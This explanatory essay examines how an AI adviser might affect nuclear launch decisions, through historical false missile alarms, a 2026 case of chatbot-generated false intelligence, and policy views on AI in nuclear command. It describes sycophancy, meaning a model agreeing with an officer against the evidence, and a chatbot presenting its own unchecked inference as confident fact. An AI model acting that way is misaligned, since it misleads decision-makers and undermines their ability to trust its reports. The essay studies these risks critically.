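# How an AI adviser should behave when its advice could trigger an irreversible catastrophe

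## Missile warnings, minutes to decide, and where AI advice enters

A missile warning is a report that another country appears to have fired missiles that are still in the air. The United States and Russia have both run warning satellites and radars since the Cold War, and a leader in either country who receives a warning could order a nuclear reply before the first warhead lands. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile in flight, so a reply to a false warning would start a nuclear war. Warning systems have produced serious false alarms, including in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

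An AI adviser is a system that informs or recommends but has no power to act. The decision-maker is the person who receives the advice and can order the irreversible act. In the United States that is the president, who alone may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Militaries are now adding AI to the work that supports such decisions, though mostly not to advise the president directly. How such a system should behave when an alarm may be false depends a good deal on how little time there is to decide.

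### From launch to decision

The US government publishes no timetable for its warning chain, so the minutes given here are rough figures from the open literature on nuclear command, much of it by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer. They apply to an intercontinental missile fired from Russia, which takes about 30 minutes to arrive.

Infrared satellites give the first sign. A missile's engines burn for three to five minutes, and the exhaust is hot enough for a satellite to detect within about a minute of launch. Computers track this moving point of heat to estimate what kind of missile it is and roughly where it is going. When the engines cut out, the heat disappears and the warheads coast through space. The next sensors to detect them are large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain, which bounce radio waves off them. The curve of the earth hides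 the warheads from these radars at first, so radar contact comes perhaps ten minutes or more after launch.

Duty officers have about three minutes from the first data to state how confident they are that North America is under attack. Three military commands share the work, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, a set of written questions and answers for the officer who now heads US Strategic Command. Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the computer system that fuses the data. NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command, handles aerospace warning for the continent. Strategic Command operates the nuclear forces and is responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. If the officers cannot dismiss the alarm, senior commanders and then the president join a conference call, where the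 president may hear a summary of the options that lasts a minute or less.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 1 | An infrared satellite detects the exhaust |
| 2 to 5 | Duty officers assess the data and state their confidence |
| 5 to 10 | A conference call gathers commanders and reaches the president |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars pick up the warheads |
| 10 to 20 | The president hears the options and decides |
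| By about 25 | Silo-based missiles must be gone; passing the order and firing takes some five minutes |
| About 30 | The first warheads land |

The steps overlap, and a slow phone connection or a confused first report reduces the president's time to decide, which most accounts put at six to ten minutes. On this timetable, the president is already on the phone by about the time the radar evidence arrives. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could land in under fifteen minutes, leaving even less time. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope.

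### Why silos set the deadline

Launch on warning means firing in reply to a reported attack before any warhead has landed. American policy allows this but does not require it. The option exists mostly because the United States keeps about 400 intercontinental missiles in underground silos whose positions Russian planners have known for decades. A president who waits for a nuclear explosion on American soil to confirm the attack may lose most of those missiles before they can be launched.

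Missile submarines do not force that choice, because an attacker cannot reliably find them at sea. Their crews could fire hours or days later, after everyone knows what happened. Bombers can take off on a warning and turn back. Waiting is still risky, because a strike on Washington could kill the president or cut the links that carry orders to the submarines. But the 25-minute mark in the table comes from the silos, and a president willing to risk losing them would have far longer to find out whether the alarm was real.

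When the Senate Armed Services Committee asked whether the silo force should stand at a lower state of alert, Correll said no, arguing that these missiles are the most responsive part of the arsenal and deter any attack short of a full-scale one. This is a fairly strong argument for having hundreds of widely scattered silos, since an attacker would have to hit them all. It is a weaker argument that the missiles must be launched before anyone has established that an attack is real, though the possibility of such a launch is presumably part of the deterrent.

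### The vocabulary of alarms

Missile warning can fail in the same two ways as a household smoke detector. A *false alarm* is a warning of attack when no attack is under way, as when burnt toast sets off the detector. A *miss* is a real attack that nobody reports, or that somebody reports as false, as when the detector's battery is flat during a fire, or the family hears the alarm and assumes it's toast again. In both cases, making the system more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms.

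The *base rate* is how likely an attack is before anyone takes the alarm into account. Burnt toast is much more common than a kitchen fire, so most smoke alarms go off because of toast, even when the detector works as intended. A sensible person would be persuaded that the danger is real by *independent confirmation*, meaning agreement from a second sensor that works on a different physical principle and shares no equipment with the first. Smelling smoke counts, but a second detector on the same faulty circuit does not, because one fault can set off both. In missile warning, radar echoes are supposed to independently confirm the satellites' heat readings, so it is a serious problem that the radar evidence arrives late.

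*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about three in ten of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. (Nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed country has never happened, which makes it an awkward thing to be calibrated about.)

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence they can see against it, like the driver who obeys the satnav past a "road closed" sign. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to despite the evidence, as when a chatbot abandons a correct sum because the user insists that it is wrong. The two are worse together than either is alone, because an officer who half believes in the attack can push a model into agreeing and then count that agreement as a second opinion.

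### Where AI could enter

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence described how military data usually travel from a sensor, through a series of people, to a weapon, and predicted that AI would take over some of the stages in between. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quoted the passage in the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and warned that the speed AI makes possible may weaken human oversight of both war plans and decisions. The missile warning chain is one of the clearest examples of this path. AI could clean the sensor data, combine the sources, summarise the result for officers or recommend a course of action, but there is less public evidence about each step closer to the president.

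Cleaning the data is the least controversial use of AI. In today's warning systems, software detects and tracks possible launches, and people interpret what it finds. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software was meant to use an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it was likely to be a missile. Agahi does not say whether the software now runs in the live warning system. The paper also describes two proposed uses: a model could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or it could look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to broken equipment, which caused several past false alarms.

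Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that very little data from nuclear crises exists to train such a model, so a system that learned from peacetime or from other kinds of crisis may misread the signals in a nuclear one. Messmer adds that it is hard to trace how neural networks reach a result, which matters when an operator has perhaps two minutes to challenge it. Messmer still thinks AI in early warning could help, because faster analysis might leave leaders with more time. Leaders would get that time only if nobody else in the chain used it up.

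*Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is a request for bids, due on 24 September 2026, from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. DIU wants software that merges live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software should tell closely spaced objects apart, attribute events to particular actors, and attach a confidence score to each alert. Results should appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, and ideally within two. DIU also wants the alerts to be usable whether an analyst takes part in each step, a human supervises, or the workflow is automated.

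DIU's description of the software does not mention nuclear warning. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presents the project as a tool for missile defence, where operators must decide within moments which incoming objects warrant a scarce interceptor. The five-second limit fits that reading. In the nuclear chain, people spend the minutes assessing, telephoning and briefing, so saving a few seconds of computing would make little difference. Agahi, however, discusses the same project as part of the future of early warning, and there are grounds for the connection. Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Strategic Command and Space Command were already working on the attack-warning requirements of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. He also favoured feeding "non-traditional" sensors into the warning system so that commanders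 can better advise national leaders. It is therefore reasonable to infer, though not established, that software of this kind will eventually shape nuclear warnings.

DIU's request sets a number for delay and a number for data throughput, but none for false alarms. Bidders must supply confidence scores, "transparent reasoning", a record of where the data came from, and documents that let the government evaluate their models. They don't have to demonstrate that they can validate the model against realistic test cases, although doing so would set a bid apart. If nobody has checked a confidence score against outcomes, nobody knows whether it is accurate, but people will probably still find it persuasive.

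AI's role closer to the commanders is harder to determine because officials describe it in very general terms. Kimball quotes the then head of Strategic Command saying in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage", and the current head saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help to interpret vast streams of data. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that in August 2026 Correll listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's activities as it modernised nuclear command and control. None of these remarks mentions a system that summarises a missile warning for a duty officer. The March statement referred to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce, and it could apply as easily to logistics and planning staff as to the people watching for launches.

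Outside experts disagree about how far AI has moved into nuclear weapons systems. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams writes that AI is already moving into intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, but she doesn't name a system. Three months earlier, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses at the Pentagon were "clearly taking a back seat" to ordinary planning, intelligence and office work. Their only nuclear example was cybersecurity for the command network. Their account is more specific, and Williams had some reason to stress the urgency because she was arguing for a new round of safety reviews. But both accounts can be right, because an intelligence summary written with AI for general use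 can reach a nuclear commander without anyone having decided to put AI into nuclear command.

None of these public sources describes an AI system that recommends a nuclear course of action. Kimball reports that some advocates want automation to help commanders, "up to and including the president", select among options, but this is a proposal, not an existing programme. Militaries already use AI advice in conventional war. Agahi writes that the US military used AI to identify potential targets in the 2026 war against Iran and greatly shortened the time targeting took. Messmer notes that most military AI of this kind is decision support, and that people often lack the time to assess its recommendations. Extending its use to nuclear options would need no new technology, but whether anyone intends to do so is unknown.

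### Promises and law on human control

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly pledged, in some form, to keep humans in control of nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France made a joint commitment in 2022, and China followed in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on the principle. Scharre and Depp call that agreement a valuable first step with much work left to do. Messmer describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, which is much stronger than what the two presidents affirmed, because a human can control a decision that rests almost entirely on a machine's assessment.

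American law has the same gap. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, makes it US policy, without banning anything, that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the ..." on nuclear weapons. President Biden signed the act on 23 December 2024 (Arms Control Association, *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*). Because the principle covers only the "execution" of decisions, it protects the steps between a president's decision and a launch, but not the steps that lead up to the decision. In the same section, Congress welcomed the "considered use" of AI to strengthen the security of early warning networks.

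The 2022 commitment is broader, at least on paper, because the three governments promised human control and involvement in actions critical to informing a nuclear decision as well as executing it. But they might meet that commitment by having an officer read an AI summary aloud on the conference call.

Newer American proposals concern the use of force in general. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the next annual defence bill so that humans retain authority over the lethal use of force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The following month the Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The panel's approval does not make the rules law, and a rule about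 who holds authority, even if it were enacted, would not govern what that person hears before deciding.

Williams says it is unclear what meaningful human control amounts to when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or when AI has sped events up so much that they have no choice. Suppose that at minute nine, a satellite has reported several launches and no radar has yet had the chance to confirm or contradict the report. From the same data, an AI adviser could display either "attack, 92 per cent confidence" or "one type of sensor, no radar contact yet, cause uncertain". In both cases the president keeps full legal control and the adviser cannot launch anything, but its wording may determine what the president decides.

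## False alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and an AI-made one in 2026

Warning officers had to choose their words in this way several times during the Cold War, without AI. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the best documented, because many of the officials' memos about them are now public. We know about the Soviet alarm of 1983 largely from one officer's recollections. In 2026 a chatbot produced false intelligence that sent American forces after a Chinese ship, but only anonymous sources have described what happened. All these errors look obvious in hindsight, so it is fair to ask only what an adviser could have told a decision-maker from the data available at the time.

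American officers at the time handled a possible attack through three levels of conference call. Duty officers held a missile display conference whenever a sensor detected something unusual, which happened well over a thousand times a year. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started protective steps such as readying the airborne command posts. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the alarms, found that nobody had ever convened one.

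### NORAD, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the warning display at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, reports that the same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Another Archive posting puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400.

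The data came from a simulated attack. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the same account. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD was using the simulation to test its new computers, and the data somehow crossed into the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

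Evidence that there was no attack was available almost at once. Defence Secretary Harold Brown listed it for President Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a note by the White House military aide William Odom. The warning satellites and radars were both working. The satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected nothing, although the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers, noticed the mismatch within 60 seconds. NORAD's own staff began to notice it after about a minute.

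Brown wrote that the officers conclusively judged the attack spurious in under six minutes. The Air Force history page *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's statement that no attack was under way. The two figures may cover different intervals. Either delay would have used up much of the flight time of a missile launched from a submarine near the coast.

Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert, whereas Kimball (2019) writes that the bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's account probably deserves more weight because he gave it in a secret memo that same month, but he was also trying to reassure Carter, and officials were not always careful with the details. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department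 of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), diplomats told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but the political scientist Scott Sagan later pointed out that there had been no earlier alert.

The Pentagon demanded an answer, and the deputy director for operations there convened a threat assessment conference. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, gave a more dramatic account, in which Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive places these calls on 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because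 the false display that night began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and jumped from 200 missiles to 2,020.

An adviser that judged the November alarm by whether the attack looked realistic would have done badly, because somebody had designed the scenario to look realistic. Brown conceded that the indications were "not immediately identifiable as spurious" to NORAD's staff. But an adviser that could also read the sensor feeds might have said within a minute: "The display shows over 200 submarine missiles. The satellites and radars are working and show none. I don't know where the display is getting its data." It mattered that the sensors were working, because a broken radar would also have shown no missiles. The case tests doubt about the source, the habit of asking where a picture came from before asking what it shows.

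Brown told Carter that new rules for connecting test computers had made a repeat impossible. Less than four months later, test data went out as real on two successive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March a radar computer processed a simulated target as real. On 6 March somebody set a switch to the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia. Staff caught both errors quickly. On 6 March it helped that everyone who received the data had known about the test for 72 hours and was on an open voice line. In these cases, a test schedule would have helped an AI adviser more than a better understanding of Soviet strategy.

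### NORAD, June 1980

The next false alarms looked much less like an attack. On 28 May 1980 SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while a display at the Pentagon's backup command centre showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, and NORAD began to look for a technical fault. A longer incident followed six days later. The timeline below combines the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which is Brown's memo to Carter, with the senators' report and a NORAD chronology. The accounts differ by a minute or so in places.

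| Minutes after the first false display, 3 June | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, and 200 within seconds |
| 2 | SAC orders its bomber and tanker crews to start engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
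| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The duty officer upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally states that there is no attack |
| 32 to 33 | The conference and the SAC alert end |

At one point the display showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had all, supposedly, already landed.

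The cause was a 46-cent chip in a device that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. NORAD constantly transmitted a message to prove that the lines worked, using the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, though this does not obviously explain a display of 9,000. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so officers there could not see the false numbers they were sending out. Brown later wrote to Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

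Hart and Goldwater found that officers had three good reasons to disbelieve the displays. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to the Pentagon confirms that several key sensors fed directly into SAC and the Pentagon and gave no sign of an attack. In a later memo, *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), the defence secretary told Carter that the right people had recognised the indication as false within two or three minutes.

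That makes the remaining half hour hard to explain. Real missiles would have landed before the conference ended. The senators wrote that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This seems generous, since the conference was an escalation and led to an aircraft taking off. According to the senators, the aircraft left after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

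The pressure to act came mostly from procedure. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, because bombers on the ground are easy targets. On 6 June NORAD returned its equipment to the 3 June configuration to find the fault, and reproduced it. SAC's crews started their engines again. The display conference lasted only a few minutes, but SAC stayed on alert until 17 minutes after the first false display. Starting engines is reversible, and the senators defended it as prudent. Still, SAC afterwards told its duty officers that under most conditions they should first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

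The senators concluded that the United States had in no way come close to starting a nuclear war. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, found that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis" and that the failures behind them were preventable. Both conclusions can be true, because the Soviet Union could have reacted to the American alert. When a journalist asked Pentagon officials whether each side's precautions might set off the other's, an unnamed official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Sagan argues that the same faults could have had worse consequences during a political crisis, or if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment. That is plausible, but the senators seem to be right about the night itself, because nobody in the command posts appears to have believed the numbers for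 long.

Two minutes into the 3 June alarm, an adviser at SAC could have said: "The count went from 2 to 200 in seconds. The satellites and coastal radars show nothing. Every sign of an attack has come down one line from NORAD." By minute 12 the Pentagon's display also showed an attack, and a careless adviser might have counted that as a second source. But one failure had made several displays wrong, and the case tests whether an adviser checks for such a shared fault. The officers were also fairly lucky that the failed chip sent different numbers to different places. If it had sent the same numbers everywhere, the displays would have agreed.

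An adviser that merely came to expect false alarms would eventually miss a real attack. Brown wrote that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". The senators asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that arrived while they were still looking for a fault. So an adviser would need to say which line it distrusts and why, and keep watching the sensors that still work.

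### Serpukhov-15, 26 September 1983

Serpukhov-15 was a bunker south of Moscow that controlled the Soviet Union's new missile warning satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, an engineer who knew the system well, was the duty officer there on the night of 25 to 26 September 1983. Most of the story comes from interviews he gave after the Cold War, including one with The Washington Post in 1999 and one with the BBC in 2013. No public records like Brown's memos exist to check his account against.

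Soon after midnight a siren went off and a panel lit up, reporting a launch from the United States. The computer gave the report its highest reliability rating. The system then reported four more launches, and the warning changed to a missile attack.

Sunlight caused the false alarm. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against the dark of space. That night the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. Investigators worked this out only later, and Petrov could not have known it at the time.

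A computer's confidence rating had already proved a poor guide on the American side. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), the White House aide Odom wrote that one of three radars on the west coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile towards Oregon. The real cause, according to Hart and Goldwater, was a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom found the 4 a.m. phone call "chilling" and wondered what to do with the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In both countries, the system's high confidence that it had detected something was not good grounds for calling it a missile.

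Petrov had much less contrary evidence than the Americans did, because he had no second sensor like the ones that had settled their alarms within minutes. By his account, the staff who watched the satellite's visual images could not see a missile, but his instructions gave priority to the computer. Soviet ground radars showed nothing either, but this was weak evidence because real missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon so soon after launch.

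Petrov took about five minutes to decide, with a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other. By most accounts the system had already sent its warning up the chain of command automatically, so his superiors wanted to hear whether he stood by it. Their rank and the deadline put him under pressure to confirm the alarm, but neither was evidence that it was real. He reported a false alarm, then waited perhaps a quarter of an hour for the radars to show whether he was right. His superiors praised him at first and later reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log.

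It is hard to tell whether Petrov judged by evidence, distrust or luck, because what he said supports all three. His best-known reason was that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The small number was real evidence of a false alarm, since such a strike would leave most of the Soviet arsenal free to reply. It wasn't conclusive, because Soviet planners also feared a small opening strike on their leaders and command links. It also depended on how many false missiles the clouds happened to produce. By the same reasoning, the 1,400 missiles displayed in the American false alarm of November 1979 would easily have looked like a real attack.

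Petrov's second reason was that the satellite system was new and, in his view, not yet reliable. That is evidence about the source, provided he would have doubted a true warning from it just as readily. He also cited a gut feeling, and put his confidence at no better than even. He told the BBC that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, used to giving and obeying orders, and that his country was lucky to have had him on shift. He probably had decent reasons that fell well short of proof, and another officer with the same data could probably have reported an attack without breaking any rule.

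People also disagree about how close this came to war. Petrov could not launch anything. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations argued that neither country would even consider using nuclear weapons on data from a single system, without confirmation from radars and other sources. On this view, the radars would have shown that the alarm was false whatever Petrov said. Bruce Blair thought the danger was much greater, because Soviet leaders expected an attack and were ready to retaliate quickly.

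There is good evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, had earlier headed the KGB and made it the agency's main objective "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech that the National Security Archive (2018) found in Ukrainian KGB files. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret American review of 1990, which concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" in 1983. Both documents concern the wider war scare, not Petrov's alarm. They make it more believable that a confirmed warning would have frightened the people who received it, but they don't show that anyone would have fired before the radars reported. The popular claim that Petrov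 saved the world depends on someone doing so, which nobody has established.

An adviser in the bunker could not have worked out that sunlight on clouds had caused the alarm, but it could have said: "One satellite system reports five launches. We can't independently confirm this for about another ten minutes. Five missiles would be an odd first strike, and this system is new. I can't confirm an attack." The case tests whether an adviser will refuse to confirm an attack before the evidence that would settle the question has had time to arrive.

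Petrov reported the alarm as false, a judgment he later described as a coin toss. An adviser that reported its uncertainty faithfully would have called the alarm "unconfirmed". That would have been more accurate, but it might have left frightened commanders with an unresolved alarm and ten minutes to think about it, so it is not obvious which answer was safer.

### Norway, 25 January 1995

In 1995 Russian radar correctly detected a launch, but it was a large research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had fired from Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Radar operators saw a fast object climbing from the Norwegian Sea area, much as a missile from an American submarine would. A single missile could have been the start of a larger attack if it was meant to blind the radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. The warning reached Boris Yeltsin, who said the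 next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the operators could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It remains unclear how seriously anyone considered striking back.

Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. An adviser checking for broken equipment would have found none; it needed the notice or, without it, a few more minutes of tracking. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records a milder version of the same problem in the United States in March 1980. Soviet forces test-fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the possible landing area for one of them at first included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a threat assessment conference and closed it five minutes later, once they could tell that the missiles would land in Kamchatka,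 in the Soviet far east.

### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

In the older cases, a warning system gave people bad data. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI system gave bad data to an analyst who had asked it for help. The resulting intelligence report, which circulated across the US military, stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, CNN revealed that September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

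CNN's account, which nuclear-news (2026) reposted, comes from four anonymous sources. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. The analyst, who worked in special operations, had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, a format officers are used to trusting. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

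The contrary evidence was presumably in the manifest all along, but nobody had a reason to go back to it until just before the operation, when officials looked into the report and learned how the analyst had made it. A ship moves slowly and the military could still call off a boarding party, so there was no six-minute deadline. Lillis and Cohen do not describe anyone demanding a quick answer in this case, though some older intelligence officials told them that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports faster.

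One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second claim is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and all the details come from a single news organisation. But four people described the same basic sequence of events, which requires no unusual technology or carelessness.

The chatbot could have said, "The manifest does not clearly identify this material. The identification is my own inference, and nobody has checked it." This case again tests whether an adviser doubts its source, but here the source was the adviser itself. It also tests whether the adviser checks for a shared fault. One chatbot had interpreted both the public information and the intercepted signals, so a single error could make them look like two kinds of evidence in agreement. The warning would also have had to remain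 in the text after the second step, in which AI rewrote the finding as a standard report. Otherwise, the officers planning the boarding would have read the same confident sentence about nuclear components.

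## Four views of what the adviser should do

In each of these false alarms, an adviser could have described the evidence and its gaps without telling anyone what to do. People who work on nuclear weapons hold roughly four views on whether an AI should do more than that, and some would not let it do even that much. Suppose again that it is minute nine, a satellite has reported several launches, and the radars cannot detect the missiles yet.

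| View | What the president would hear from the AI adviser |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | Nothing. Officers give the briefing. |
| Reporting only | "One satellite system reports launches. Radar can't check this for several minutes. I put the chance of a real attack at 20 per cent, and this sensor has mistaken sunlight for missiles before." |
| Leaning towards delay | The same report, then: "I recommend waiting for the radar." |
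| Serving the decision-maker's doctrine | The same report, then whatever the government's own policy prescribes for an unconfirmed launch, which could be to wait or to fire. |

Hardly anyone has written about this exact choice. Most published arguments are about AI in nuclear command as a whole, so readers often have to infer what a writer would want from an adviser that cannot launch weapons.

### Exclusion

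Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the group that wrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, holds this view outright. At the *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held in January by the Washington think tank CSIS, he opposed the motion that the United States should rely more on AI for nuclear decisions. He called AI "a completely unreliable technology that we do not understand".

Scharre's main argument is about learned models, which pick up patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such a model would have no nuclear war to learn from, but it might still work well in peacetime for years, and officers would come to trust it. A real crisis would look unlike anything in the training data, so the model would be most likely to fail when people trusted it most.

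He also thinks keeping a human in charge would not help much. In 2003 the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Its operators were "nominally in control", Scharre said, but did not understand what the automation was doing. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, describes how the same thing could happen to a president. If an automated chain ran from satellite data to a high-confidence recommendation, the president would still make the decision but would know only what the machine had supplied.

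Rob Maness, a retired colonel who commanded a nuclear mission wing, also states the view outright. In Stars and Stripes (2025), he urged America to reject AI in presidential nuclear decisions, partly because a president must bear the moral weight of the act. But he also wants the government to invest in "improved intelligence fusion", which is roughly what the Pentagon is now asking AI companies to build. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation comes close to endorsing exclusion when it calls the phrase "decision support" dangerously misleading, though readers have to infer that it would accept no AI adviser at all.

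No living officer has seen a nuclear attack either, but Scharre argued that people adapt to new situations and AI cannot. That claim was sweeping in January 2025, and it is weaker now that models are far more capable. A model that has read about Petrov can at least repeat his reasoning about the five missiles, but we need to test whether it would reason that way unprompted when facing a live alarm. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, offers a version of the worry that applies even if AI is good at its job. A better model would make fewer routine errors, but it could also mislead people more convincingly, and leaders would have more reason to feel sure of themselves.

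Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who spoke for the motion, objected that AI is already part of almost the whole system, including the processing of missile-warning signals. She was using a broad legal definition that covers a lot of ordinary software. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) make a more useful distinction between rule-based automation and machine learning. They note that militaries have used rule-based automation in nuclear operations for decades, and argue that more of it, used properly, could give leaders more time. They judged machine learning too immature to run high-risk tasks without human control. So Scharre's position seems narrower than his debating speech suggested. He accepted AI for designing computer chips, for example, but objected to using it in the decision itself.

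That boundary is hard to enforce. In the case of the Chinese ship, nobody had decided to let a chatbot advise on boarding, but its conclusion appeared in an ordinary intelligence report.

### A pause, a treaty or a review

Some people have tried to turn exclusion into policy. In 2023 Alice Saltini, a researcher on AI and nuclear risk, proposed a moratorium by all nine nuclear-armed states on putting neural networks into critical nuclear command systems. It would last until engineers could explain how the networks reach their results, or at least until states agreed on strict criteria for using them. She cited as a precedent the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear tests, which gave officials time to develop alternatives such as computer simulation.

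Saltini illustrated the danger with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2029. An American warning model, trained on synthetic data, has a perfect record of detecting test launches. It reports a barrage of Chinese submarine missiles. With no time for another check, the United States fires back, but the reported missiles turn out not to exist. The model's perfect record is realistic because a real model could be scored only on test launches.

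Saltini has since moved some way from a general pause. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, she limited the moratorium to "high-risk" models and began a framework for identifying them. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), she calls for thresholds that a system must meet before anyone integrates it. She now finds AI most useful in narrow functions with backup systems and human oversight, and an AI adviser to the president would probably not count as narrow.

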